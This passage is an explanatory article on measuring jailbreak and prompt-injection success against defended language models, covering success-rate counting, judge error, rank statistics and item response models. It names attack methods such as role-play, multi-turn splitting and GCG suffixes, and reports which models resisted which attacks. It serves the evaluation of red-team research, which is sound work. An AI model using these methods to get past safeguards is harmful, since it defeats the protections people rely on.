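# Whether attack difficulty against language model defenses forms a single consistent ranking

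## What a table of attacks and defenses shows

A defended language model is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with whatever its makers rely on to stop it from producing harmful text or taking harmful actions. Some of that protection is inside the model. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model on people's judgments of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both methods are imperfect. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that the datasets are too large to clean of ordinary offensive text, and that human judgments vary and contain errors. Other protection is outside the model, such as a filter that blocks some requests or answers, or a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's words. Developers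 increasingly combine several of these protections, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Any of them counts as a defense, alone or combined, and so does a model with only its own training.

An attack is a prompt or method for getting past a defense. A jailbreak tries to make the model answer a request that its rules forbid. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) lists role-play, obscured wording, indirect intent and splitting one request over several turns among the common methods. Many models also read other people's text while they work, as an email assistant does. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in that text, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's.

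Red-teaming means running such attacks to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. It began mostly as a way to collect examples of failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming now often produces numbers, which people routinely use to call one system safer than another.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. A tester takes a list of things the model should not do, say 100 forbidden requests, applies an attack to each and sends the results to the defended model. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, then decides whether each response gives the forbidden answer. If the attack succeeds on 23 of the 100 requests, the ASR is 23%. The denominator is the number of forbidden requests, not the number of tries, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring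 AI systems, makes clear. The judge's mistakes and the rules for counting tries can therefore change the ASR a lot. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), one family of attacks went from the top of a ranking to the bottom when only the evaluation procedure changed.

### Rows, columns and cells

An ASR measures one attack against one defense, so the ASRs for many pairs can be arranged in a table with attacks as rows and defenses as columns. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) produced a table with 300 cells in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks as working code, then ran each one against ten models with the same set of harmful instructions and the same judge, GPT-4o.

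The columns in their table are models without added safeguards, while other researchers use the safeguards themselves as columns. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three earlier tables, with 9 attacks by 7 defenses, 19 by 9, and 9 by 9, and notes that no defense was universally best in either table with nine defenses. This is only limited evidence against a consistent ranking, because the top defense can change while the rest stay in the same order.

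The rows vary more from study to study, and can be attack prompts, attack methods or attackers. An attack prompt is one finished text, sent unchanged. An attack method is a procedure for producing such texts. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a model, a set of requests and a judge, and returns a set of transformations that each alter a plain request. An attacker is the person or program that picks the methods, runs them and decides when to give up.

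A table whose rows are fixed prompts can rank the same defenses differently from a table whose rows are attackers, without an error in either, because attackers can change settings and try again. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined two attack methods under many settings and found that the best single setting missed requests that other settings of the same method got through. Repeated attempts raise the success rate further, and Help Net Security puts it at about 50% for prompt injection when the attacker has ten attempts.

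### Same order, different gaps, reversed order

Suppose three attacks meet three defenses with the following success rates, in percent. Lower is better for the defense.

| | Defense A | Defense B | Defense C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Attack 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Attack 3 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

A is the hardest to defeat in every row, followed by B and then C. The gaps are also the same in every row, with B letting through 10 points more than A, and C 20 points more than B. The row and column averages are therefore enough to fill in all nine cells.

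Now keep the order and let the gaps vary.

| | Defense A | Defense B | Defense C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Attack 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Attack 3 | 60 | 65 | 95 |

Defense B is nearly as good as defense A against attacks 1 and 3 but much worse against attack 2, so the row and column averages no longer determine the value in each cell. Statisticians call the part that the averages don't explain, which depends on the particular pairing of attack and defense, an interaction.

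In the last table the order itself gives way.

| | Defense A | Defense B | Defense C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Attack 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Attack 3 | 80 | 40 | 25 |

From most to least resistant, the defenses run A, B, C under attack 1, then B, A, C under attack 2, and C, B, A under attack 3. A reversal is two defenses changing places like this when the attack changes. (With enough reversals, a majority of attacks can even rank three defenses in a circle.)

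Whether a table shows an interaction can depend on the choice of units. Going from 10% to 20% and going from 50% to 60% are both increases of 10 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 and the second by 1.5. The first table therefore has an interaction in odds but not in percentage points. A reversal remains under any conversion that keeps larger numbers larger, because the order within each row stays the same.

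This difference determines whether a single score per defense is safe to use. In the first two tables, every average over the attacks, however weighted, puts A first and C last. In the third, the plain averages are 30% for B, 47% for A and 52% for C, so B ranks first. If the tester had included five near-copies of attack 1 instead of one, the averages would be 26% for A, 30% for B and 56% for C, and A would rank first even though no defense had changed. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which tests a defense of that name, raises this problem for real benchmarks, where success rates pooled over attacks depend on both the quality of the defense and which attacks are on the list.

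### Two rankings, and who relies on them

"Attack difficulty forms a single ranking" can mean that defenses keep the same order whichever attack they face, or that attacks keep the same order whichever defense they face. One can be true without the other. Suppose a table shows one attack scoring 10, 20 and 60 against three defenses and another scoring 5, 30 and 40, where higher scores mean stronger attacks. The defenses keep the same order under both attacks, but the first attack is stronger against the first and third defenses and weaker against the second, so there is no single ranking of the attacks.

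Some of Fang and colleagues' results contradict both claims. The researchers sorted their 30 methods by how each one searches for a working prompt. Methods that draw many candidate prompts and keep the best had an average success rate of 50.9% against GPT-5.1 and 45.0% against GPT-4. Methods that revise the prompt based on the model's replies averaged 26.8% against GPT-5.1 and 71.5% against GPT-4. GPT-4 was slightly more resistant to the first group, GPT-5.1 was far more resistant to the second, and which type of attack worked better depended on the target. Individual methods may not follow these group averages.

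People act mostly on the ranking of defenses. A company compares a few models before buying access to one, a developer decides whether a new safeguard beats the old one, and an evaluator publishes a leaderboard. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the typical reasoning, which is that if model A has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.12 and model B has 0.31, then A is safer.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) shows how scores from one kind of attack can mislead a buyer. Conley and Chang, at the networking company Cisco, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% with multi-turn attacks, while the rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.89%. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores would have ranked GPT-5.4 far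 ahead of Nova 2 Lite, even though multi-turn attacks succeeded about three times as often against it. Conley and Chang warn that organizations choosing mainly on published single-turn scores risk misranking the candidates "by a wide margin".

A low average attack success rate (ASR) can mislead even where the ranking it gives is mostly right. GPT-OSS-120B had an average ASR of 9.13% over Fang and colleagues' 30 attacks. Half of the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. For a developer deciding what to fix next, that 82% result is more useful than the average.

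### Counting how far two orders agree

The simplest measure of how much two attacks' rankings of the defenses differ is the share of defense pairs that appear in opposite orders. With $n$ defenses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and two unrelated rankings reverse about half of them.

Kendall's tau is the same count on a different scale. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* defines it as the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total. When there are no ties this comes to

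$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times (\text{share of pairs reversed}).$$

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposite. Because tau depends only on order, it is the same whether the results are expressed as percentages or odds.

Four of Conley and Chang's fifteen models show how the order can change between attack types, though they do not represent the whole set. Under single prompts, the order from most to least resistant is Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Nova 2 Lite. Under multi-turn attack, Nova 2 Lite is the most resistant and the other three keep their order behind it. Three of the six pairs reverse, all involving Nova 2 Lite, so tau is 0. Two unrelated orders would also give a tau of 0 on average, although here only one model moved. The reversal between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 is uncertain, because they are 3.3 points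 apart under multi-turn attack, with roughly 470 attacks per model, and chance alone could plausibly produce that gap.

High values of tau need the same caution when there are few defenses. In an example from *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Abdi, 2007), two experts rank four wines and disagree about one pair, which gives a tau of 0.67. A tau at least that high would occur by chance 17% of the time, because 4 of the 24 possible orders match the first expert that well or better. With four items, only a perfect match passes the usual 5% test.

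Ties are common in attack data because a strong defense may stop many attacks completely. When the 30 attacks are ranked by their success against GPT-OSS-120B, 15 are tied at 0%, so 105 of the 435 pairs have no order. The shortcut that uses the share of reversals doesn't work when there are ties. A corrected formula keeps the same numerator and divides it by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings.

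Tau compares two orders at a time. For a whole table there is Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance. Let each of $m$ attacks rank $n$ defenses, add up the ranks that each defense receives to get its total $R_i$, and let $\bar{R}$ be the mean of those totals. In the notation of *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction*, a paper on educational and psychological tests,

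$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar{R})^2.$$

W is 1 when every attack gives the same ranking, which puts the rank totals as far apart as possible, and 0 when the rankings cancel out and the totals are equal. The first two invented tables both have a W of 1, despite their different gaps. In the third, the rank totals are 6 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, so $S$ is 2 and W is 0.11.

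Unrelated orders still give a W above zero, about $1/m$ on average, which is 0.33 for three attacks and 0.125 for eight. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared eight tools that measure social bias in language models. Their rankings of nine models had a W of 0.07, against an average of 0.12 for shuffled rankings, and the mean tau between pairs of tools was −0.05. In a table of that size, W had to exceed 0.23 to be distinguishable from chance, so the result rules out strong agreement between the tools but not weak agreement.

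## When two attack success rates can be compared

A reversal in a table of attack success rates can come from the defenses themselves or from how the rates were measured. Different rules for counting attempts, a judge that makes more errors on one model than on another, or chance variation in a small sample can each make two defenses switch places when their true order hasn't changed.

### What a success rate estimates

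Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate for patients in general. What it estimates depends on three choices. The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals determines which forbidden requests an attacker might make, and how often. The conditions cover everything else, such as the attacker's access to the model, the model's settings and the number of tries. Once all three are fixed, each pairing of an attack with a defense has a true success probability, α, which the ASR estimates.

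Comparing two ASRs makes sense if the two α's are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR is a good measurement of its own α, which they call measurement validity. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients would not fix that.

A reversal involves four success rates, for two defenses under two attacks. The conditions may differ between the attacks, since a different attack is a different condition. Within each attack's row they have to match, because that is where the defenses are compared. (Averaging over several attackers raises separate problems, which the section on robustness scores takes up.)

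The success criterion alone can greatly change an attack success rate. A lenient criterion counts any response that goes along with the request, while a strict one counts only answers that would work. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) applied a strict criterion to responses that existing benchmarks had labeled as successful attacks. On three of four benchmarks, they rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes as irrelevant, wrong, out of order or too incomplete to use. Some models answer forbidden requests with deliberately wrong text that sounds harmful. A model that did this often would correctly rank low in robustness under the lenient criterion and high under the strict one.

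### Counting tries

Many testers let an attack try several times on each request and count the request as a success if any try works. This is a best-of-K rate, where K is the number of tries, and a rate from a single try is a one-shot rate. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then one try fails with probability $1-p$ and all K fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

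$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392.

If every request is equally hard and every defense faces the same number of attempts K, best-of-K success rates rank defenses in the same order as per-attempt success rates $p$, because a larger $p$ always gives a larger best-of-K rate. If K differs, the order can change. Suppose one defense fails on 3% of attempts and another on 10%. The first has a best-of-10 attack success rate of 26%, and the second has a one-shot rate of 10%. Comparing those two numbers from different papers would make the second defense look stronger, even though it fails more often per attempt.

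Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that govern how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking one, and reported an ASR of 0.89. The other attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues scored it on one response per request and reported an ASR of 0.31. These rates don't show which attack is stronger, because the first is close to a best-of-392 rate and the second is a one-shot rate. GCG had produced 500 candidate strings by the end of its search, so scoring 392 of those would have been a more even test.

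To see how much of the 0.89 came from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are), while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. At higher temperatures the success probability fell for many requests, but fewer requests had essentially no chance of success, and a small chance on each try adds up to a much larger chance of at least one success in 49.

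The spread of $p$ across requests therefore matters as much as its average. If a defense fails 2% of the time on every request, its one-shot rate is 2% and its best-of-50 rate is 64%. If it fails 20% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the others, the one-shot rate is still 2%, but the best-of-50 rate is only 10%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires more than the average. For the same reason, defenses may rank differently against a persistent attacker than against one who tries only once, as a later section shows.

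In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. The best-of-50 rate was 0.83. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on the same model and requests, and most of the others below 0.6. Different judges produced the two sets of figures, so the comparison is rough. These are also 2023 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current defenses. But the counting error doesn't depend on the model, so any jailbreak's best-of-K rate should be reported beside the plain request's best-of-K rate.

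Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewrites the request had a 64% success rate on the model Vicuna, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in fiction. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fiction attack five responses instead of one, the fiction attack succeeded more often, by 66% to 16%. Both attacks now had at most five responses per request, but the rewriting attack had also lost four of its starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole change.

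### Judges that err more on one defense than another

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. For one-shot tests, the expected ASR is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every defense, the expected ASR is linear in α, with a slope of TPR minus FPR. The slope is positive for any judge better than chance, so the defenses stay in the same order and only the gaps between them shrink. False reversals become possible when the error rates differ between defenses.

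Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the first has an expected ASR of 0.46 and the second 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge misses more attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, a difference that reporting only its 80% accuracy would hide.

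Changing the judge while keeping the attack the same has reversed the ranking of two defenses in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a judge built on ChatGPT.

One cause is the style of the reply. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after otherwise unchanged model replies and had eight judges rate each version. Adding a token refusal before harmful text changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A defended model that habitually apologizes before complying would therefore look safer when judged by GPT-4o-mini than by Claude Haiku 4.5.

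Differences like these can decide whether a comparison holds. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, reexamined a published test of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Under the automatic judge, by their reading of a chart, the failure rates were about 12% for o1 and 21% for Claude, a highly significant gap ($p \approx 0.004$). Under human labels, the rates were 8% and 10%, a gap that chance could easily produce ($p \approx 0.38$). Beyer and colleagues also ran two popular judges over 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. The two judges' success rates differed by as much as 24 points for some models and 25 points for some attacks.

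The worst kind of judge for a table of attacks and defenses is one whose accuracy depends on the pairing of attack and defense. Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran plain requests and four kinds of attack against four open-weight models, kept the responses that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People labeled only 1,437 of these (22%) as harmful. (The percentages for harmful and harmless are swapped in the paper.) Four other judges then classified a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average did only slightly better than chance. On plain requests, one of these judges was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B, and the pattern across models changed with the attack. Errors like these can make a table show a strong interaction between attack and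 defense even if the true rates have none.

The coin-flip accuracy was measured only on responses that a first judge had already labeled harmful. This excludes the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and are easy to classify, so accuracy over a whole test would be higher. The result still matters for rankings because the difference between a 10% ASR and a 30% one depends on how the ambiguous responses are judged.

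False positives inflate ASR more when an attack gets more tries. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each harmless response as harmful, independently each time, a defense that never produced a harmful response would still have a best-of-100 ASR of 63%. In one case plotted by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that draws very many responses had the highest reported ASR of those compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each ASR by the share of marked responses that people had also found harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar result for plain requests repeated 100 times on Llama 2 7B. The best-of-100 ASR was 100% with a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model judge, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

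### Do different judges really reorder defenses?

Changing the judge reorders defenses less often than one might expect, at least when the defenses are far apart. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the three target models kept the same order under all three judges when ASR was averaged over all eight attacks. The order of the attacks did change. Translation into rarely used languages fell from first place, with an average ASR of 96% under the refusal-phrase judge, to last, with 2.7% under the language model judge. Many of the responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor a harmful answer.

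Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept one judge model and changed only the wording of its instructions. Across twelve wordings with the same meaning, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The ranking of the six models changed much less. Kendall's tau between two wordings averaged 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DeepSeek V3 came last every time. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were close, changed order between at least two of the wordings in 84% of resamples. However, Zhang sent plain requests, and responses to jailbreaks are probably harder to judge.

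When defenses have similar scores, even the choice of the safest one is unreliable. The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study disagreed about which of four models was safest. Most judges marked 93% to 100% of each model's jailbroken replies as unsafe, so the models' scores barely differed. When the researchers resampled the replies, six of the seven language model judges kept their original choice of safest model only 39% to 85% of the time.

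A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an estimator that, in the notation used here, is the earlier formula solved for α:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In the example with 0.46 and 0.60, the correction returns 0.5 for both systems. The TPR and FPR have to be estimated from human-labeled responses, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A judge that is right 54% of the time on a balanced set has a denominator of 0.08, which multiplies any sampling error in the ASR by 12.5. Labeling responses from one model and reusing the judge's error rates for the others saves work, but it assumes that those rates are the same for every model, which is in doubt.

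### Requests labeled harmful that are not

The 160 requests in the resampling experiment came from a benchmark by Chu and colleagues, and many are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests under "Political Activities" against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. With no jailbreak, Llama 2 7B Chat had an ASR of 0.31 on the full set and Vicuna 7B had 0.52. The harmless requests inflate these rates and the 0.83 from resampling. The 0.83 can still be compared with the rates for the published jailbreaks, because they were tested on the same requests.

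Including innocent requests in a test set can make the less safe model look safer. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are innocent. One model answers 5 of the 70 harmful requests and all 30 innocent ones, for an attack success rate of 35%. Another answers 15 of the harmful requests and 10 of the innocent ones, for a rate of 25%. The second model has the lower rate because it refused 20 innocent requests, even though it answered three times as many harmful ones.

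Contested requests also make success rates harder to compare. In Zhang's experiment, changing the wording of the judge's instructions moved the measured rate by 40 points on requests about copyrighted text, and by no more than about 5 points in any other category. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which tests small language models, the rankings on three of four benchmarks depended on how the researchers counted ambiguous verdicts. The rankings were fairly stable on the fourth, which produced fewer such verdicts.

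### Reversals from chance

Even with a perfect judge and matching conditions, small samples produce reversals. Say an attack's true success rates against two defenses are 20% and 24%, and a tester runs 100 trials on each. The measured difference averages 4 points, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.24 \times 0.76}{100}} = 0.0585,$$

or 5.9 points. The worse defense therefore comes out ahead about 25% of the time, counting a tie as half. A second test of the same size goes wrong equally often. The two tests disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.247 × 0.753, or 37%. Call the tests "attack 1" and "attack 2", and more than a third of the time the table will show a reversal that isn't there.

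An imperfect judge raises this figure even if it treats both defenses alike. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, the expected rates become 42% and 44.4%. The gap shrinks to 2.4 points, and a test puts the defenses in the wrong order 37% of the time. Two tests disagree 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

In the original example, it takes about 580 trials per defense to get the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order down to 5%. Beyer and colleagues note that common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 requests and that researchers often use only 40 or 50 of them. Sending the same requests to both defenses helps because requests that are hard for one are often hard for the other, and comparing results request by request removes that shared variation.

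A model's responses also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that changing only the random seed changed a model's decision to refuse or comply 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three samples per request. A tester has to average those samples to reduce noise, because taking the best of them changes what the ASR measures.

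More trials can't fix a mistake in the setup. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B without accounting for one whitespace symbol that the model expects, the attack's success rate was 63% instead of 91%. The rate for the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable setups. Text formats differ between models, and a mismatch most affects attacks that try to make the model produce an exact string. An error like this can lower a single cell of the table and make one defense look unusually resistant to one attack.

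### What a study must report before its reversals count

Taken together, these problems set a fairly demanding standard. A study that claims a reversal between two defenses should report:

- the success criterion in words, the full list of requests, and some check that answering each request would really be a failure;
- the number of tries, the rule for turning them into one verdict per request, and the model settings, all matched for the two defenses under each attack;
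- the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each defense under each attack, from human labels on responses it marked as harmful and on responses it passed;
- an interval for the difference between the defenses under each attack, including the variation between repeated runs, with both intervals clear of zero and on opposite sides of it;
- how many comparisons the researchers looked through before they found the reversal.

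The last item matters because a big table has many chances for a fluke. If one defense is truly better than its rival against one attack and equally good against 30 others, each of those 30 comparisons has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant win for the rival. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 53%. The simplest remedy is to repeat the suspicious comparison on fresh requests.

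Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack or defense. That will reveal a judge that has failed badly, but it won't settle a comparison between two close success rates. If 50 of the 100 responses are truly harmful and the judge flags 80% of them, the 95% margin on its true positive rate is still about 11 points either way. Keeping a record of every attempt, with its response and verdict, takes little work by comparison and lets other people recalculate the success rate under a different rule or with a better judge.

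Sampling error can't plausibly explain the reversal between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite in Conley and Chang's data, because even the smaller of the two gaps, 17 points under multi-turn attack, has a standard error of only about 2 points. Judging errors could explain it, but only if they favored one model over the other by about 17 points on the multi-turn conversations or about 31 points on the single prompts.

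## How item response models place attacks and defenses on one scale

Testing 30 attacks against ten defenses produces 300 success rates, more than a buyer or developer can use. Testers usually want one number per defense. They can average the attack success rates for each defense, or they can use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. IRT gives each attack and each defense a position on a shared scale and predicts each success rate from those positions.

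A pupil's chance of answering an exam question correctly depends on how the pupil's ability compares with the question's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab applies this to red-teaming by treating the defended model as the pupil, the attack prompt as the question, and resisting the attack as the right answer. A weak attack is then an easy question, which most defended models get right, and a strong attack is a hard one.

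A shared scale helps most when the defenses haven't all faced the same attacks. If one tester tries only strong attacks on defense A and another tries only weak attacks on defense B, plain averages make A look worse than it is. IRT can correct for this by using other defenses' results to estimate how strong A's attacks were. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares the two approaches on tables with missing cells. When hard items were much more likely to be missing for some systems than for others, averages ranked the systems badly, while IRT kept a rank correlation above 0.95 with the true order, even with only 30% of the cells filled. With no cells missing, averages also stayed above 0.95.

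### Logits and the two standard models

IRT needs a way to turn a distance on the scale into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which accepts any number and returns a value between 0 and 1. It gives 12% for $z=-2$, 50% for $z=0$ and 88% for $z=2$. Its inverse is the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and a probability of 88% has a logit of 2.

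The simplest IRT model is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

$$P(\text{resist}) = \sigma(\theta - b).$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the defense's resistance and $b$ is the attack's difficulty. A defense whose resistance equals the attack's difficulty resists half the time. Each extra unit of resistance multiplies the odds of resisting by about 2.7.

The two-parameter model adds a second number for each attack:

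$$P(\text{resist}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)).$$

The new number, $a$, is the attack's discrimination. An attack with a large $a$ nearly always beats defenses somewhat below its difficulty and nearly always fails against those somewhat above it. When $a$ is small, the attack's chance of success falls only gradually as defenses get stronger. Setting $a$ to 1 for every attack gives the Rasch model.

Now take two defenses that face the same attack. Under the Rasch model, the difference between their logits is

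$$(\theta_1 - b) - (\theta_2 - b) = \theta_1 - \theta_2.$$

Under the one-parameter model, subtracting the logits of two defenses against the same attack cancels the attack's difficulty, so the defenses keep the same order and the same gap whatever the attack. Subtracting the logits of two attacks on one defense cancels the defense's strength, $\theta$, so the attacks keep one order too. Under the two-parameter model, the difference between the defenses becomes $a(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, where $a$ is the attack's discrimination. The gap varies from attack to attack, but the order can't change as long as $a$ is positive. Both models therefore assume that two defenses never reverse order, so fitting them can't reveal a reversal.

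Perline, Wright and Wainer explain in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that the Rasch model needs only the number of items each test-taker got right. When every defense has been tested against every attack, it therefore ranks defenses exactly as their average success rates do. The two-parameter model instead ranks them by a count that weights each attack in proportion to its discrimination.

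### When attack curves cross

The two-parameter model does not keep the attacks in one order. For example, the table shows how often a weak defense and a strong defense resist a sharp attack, with $a=2$ and $b=0$, and a blunt attack, with $a=0.5$ and $b=0.5$.

| | Weak defense ($\theta=-1$) | Strong defense ($\theta=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp attack | 12% | 88% |
| Blunt attack | 32% | 56% |

The strong defense does better against both attacks, but the attack an attacker should choose depends on the defense. The sharp attack is the better choice against the weak defense, where it succeeds 88% of the time and the blunt attack succeeds 68%. Against the strong defense, the blunt attack is better, with a success rate of 44% compared with 12% for the sharp attack. The curves showing the chance of resisting each attack as a function of $\theta$ cross at $\theta=-1/6$, where a defense resists either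 attack 42% of the time.

The curves of any two attacks with different discriminations cross somewhere. *Do items order?* (2020) states that items must have the same order for everyone under the Rasch model and never do under the two-parameter model. In practice, a crossing matters only if it falls within the range of real defenses. An attack with $a=1.1$ and $b=0$ crosses an attack with $a=1$ and $b=2$ at $\theta=-20$, far below any real defense, so those two attacks would keep their order in any table.

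Item curves do cross within the ability range of real test-takers. Wright and Bock (1996), in *Construct Problems with Descriptive IRT*, show fitted curves for words from a spelling test. Weak spellers found "tontine" easier than "incredulity", strong spellers found it harder, and average spellers found the two equally easy. *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research* notes that a whole set of items rarely keeps the same order of difficulty at every ability level, and that sorting items by $b$ is a mistake when their curves cross. In the example above, a list sorted by $b$ would rank the blunt attack as harder, although the weak defense resists it almost three times as often as the other attack.

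Psychometricians disagree about how to handle items whose curves cross. Wright and Bock's note concludes that a model that permits crossing "is not measurement", because the meaning of a score then depends on who earned it. Stemler and Naples, in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, write that letting the curves cross brings more information into each person's estimate, but the scale may no longer mean the same thing for everyone. Red-teamers have a practical reason to choose a model that lets curves cross. If they insisted on the Rasch model and dropped every attack that didn't fit, they would delete the attacks that affect defenses in unusual ways, and the remaining table would look orderly because of those deletions.

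### What a single scale assumes

Both models rest on three assumptions. The first is that a single quantity, the defense's resistance, accounts for its results. The second is that the curves are monotone, so more resistance never makes a defense more likely to fail. The third is local independence, which means that once you know a defense's resistance, its result against one attack does not help predict its result against another. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, a study of a reasoning test, lists the same three assumptions for a looser family of models that drops the logistic shape. A further assumption, that the curves do not cross, is needed only to put the attacks in a single order.

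Local independence fails easily in attack data. *Accounting for Local Dependence with the Rasch Model* describes one kind of violation, in which the response to one item affects the response to the next. Scoring each turn of a conversation as a separate attack would have this problem, because a language model's compliance on one turn affects its response on the next. Near-copies of one prompt also violate local independence. Twenty of them provide little more information than one, but the fitted model treats them as twenty independent items, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is and pulls the scale toward whatever that prompt measures.

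One dimension is the assumption on which the ranking depends. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook shows what an alternative looks like, with one trait for ordinary accuracy and another for adversarial robustness:

$$P = \sigma(a_{\text{std}}\,\theta_{\text{std}} + a_{\text{adv}}\,\theta_{\text{adv}} - \beta).$$

Each item has a separate discrimination for each trait, and $\beta$ sets its overall difficulty. Suppose defense A scores 2 on accuracy and 0 on robustness, while defense B scores 0 and 1. A ranks higher on items that depend only on accuracy and B on items that depend only on robustness, so their order on a mixed test depends on the mix of items. The textbook illustrates this with simulated data in which the traits are only weakly correlated, which shows what could happen to a single score but doesn't establish that real defenses behave this way.

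### When an additive scale exists

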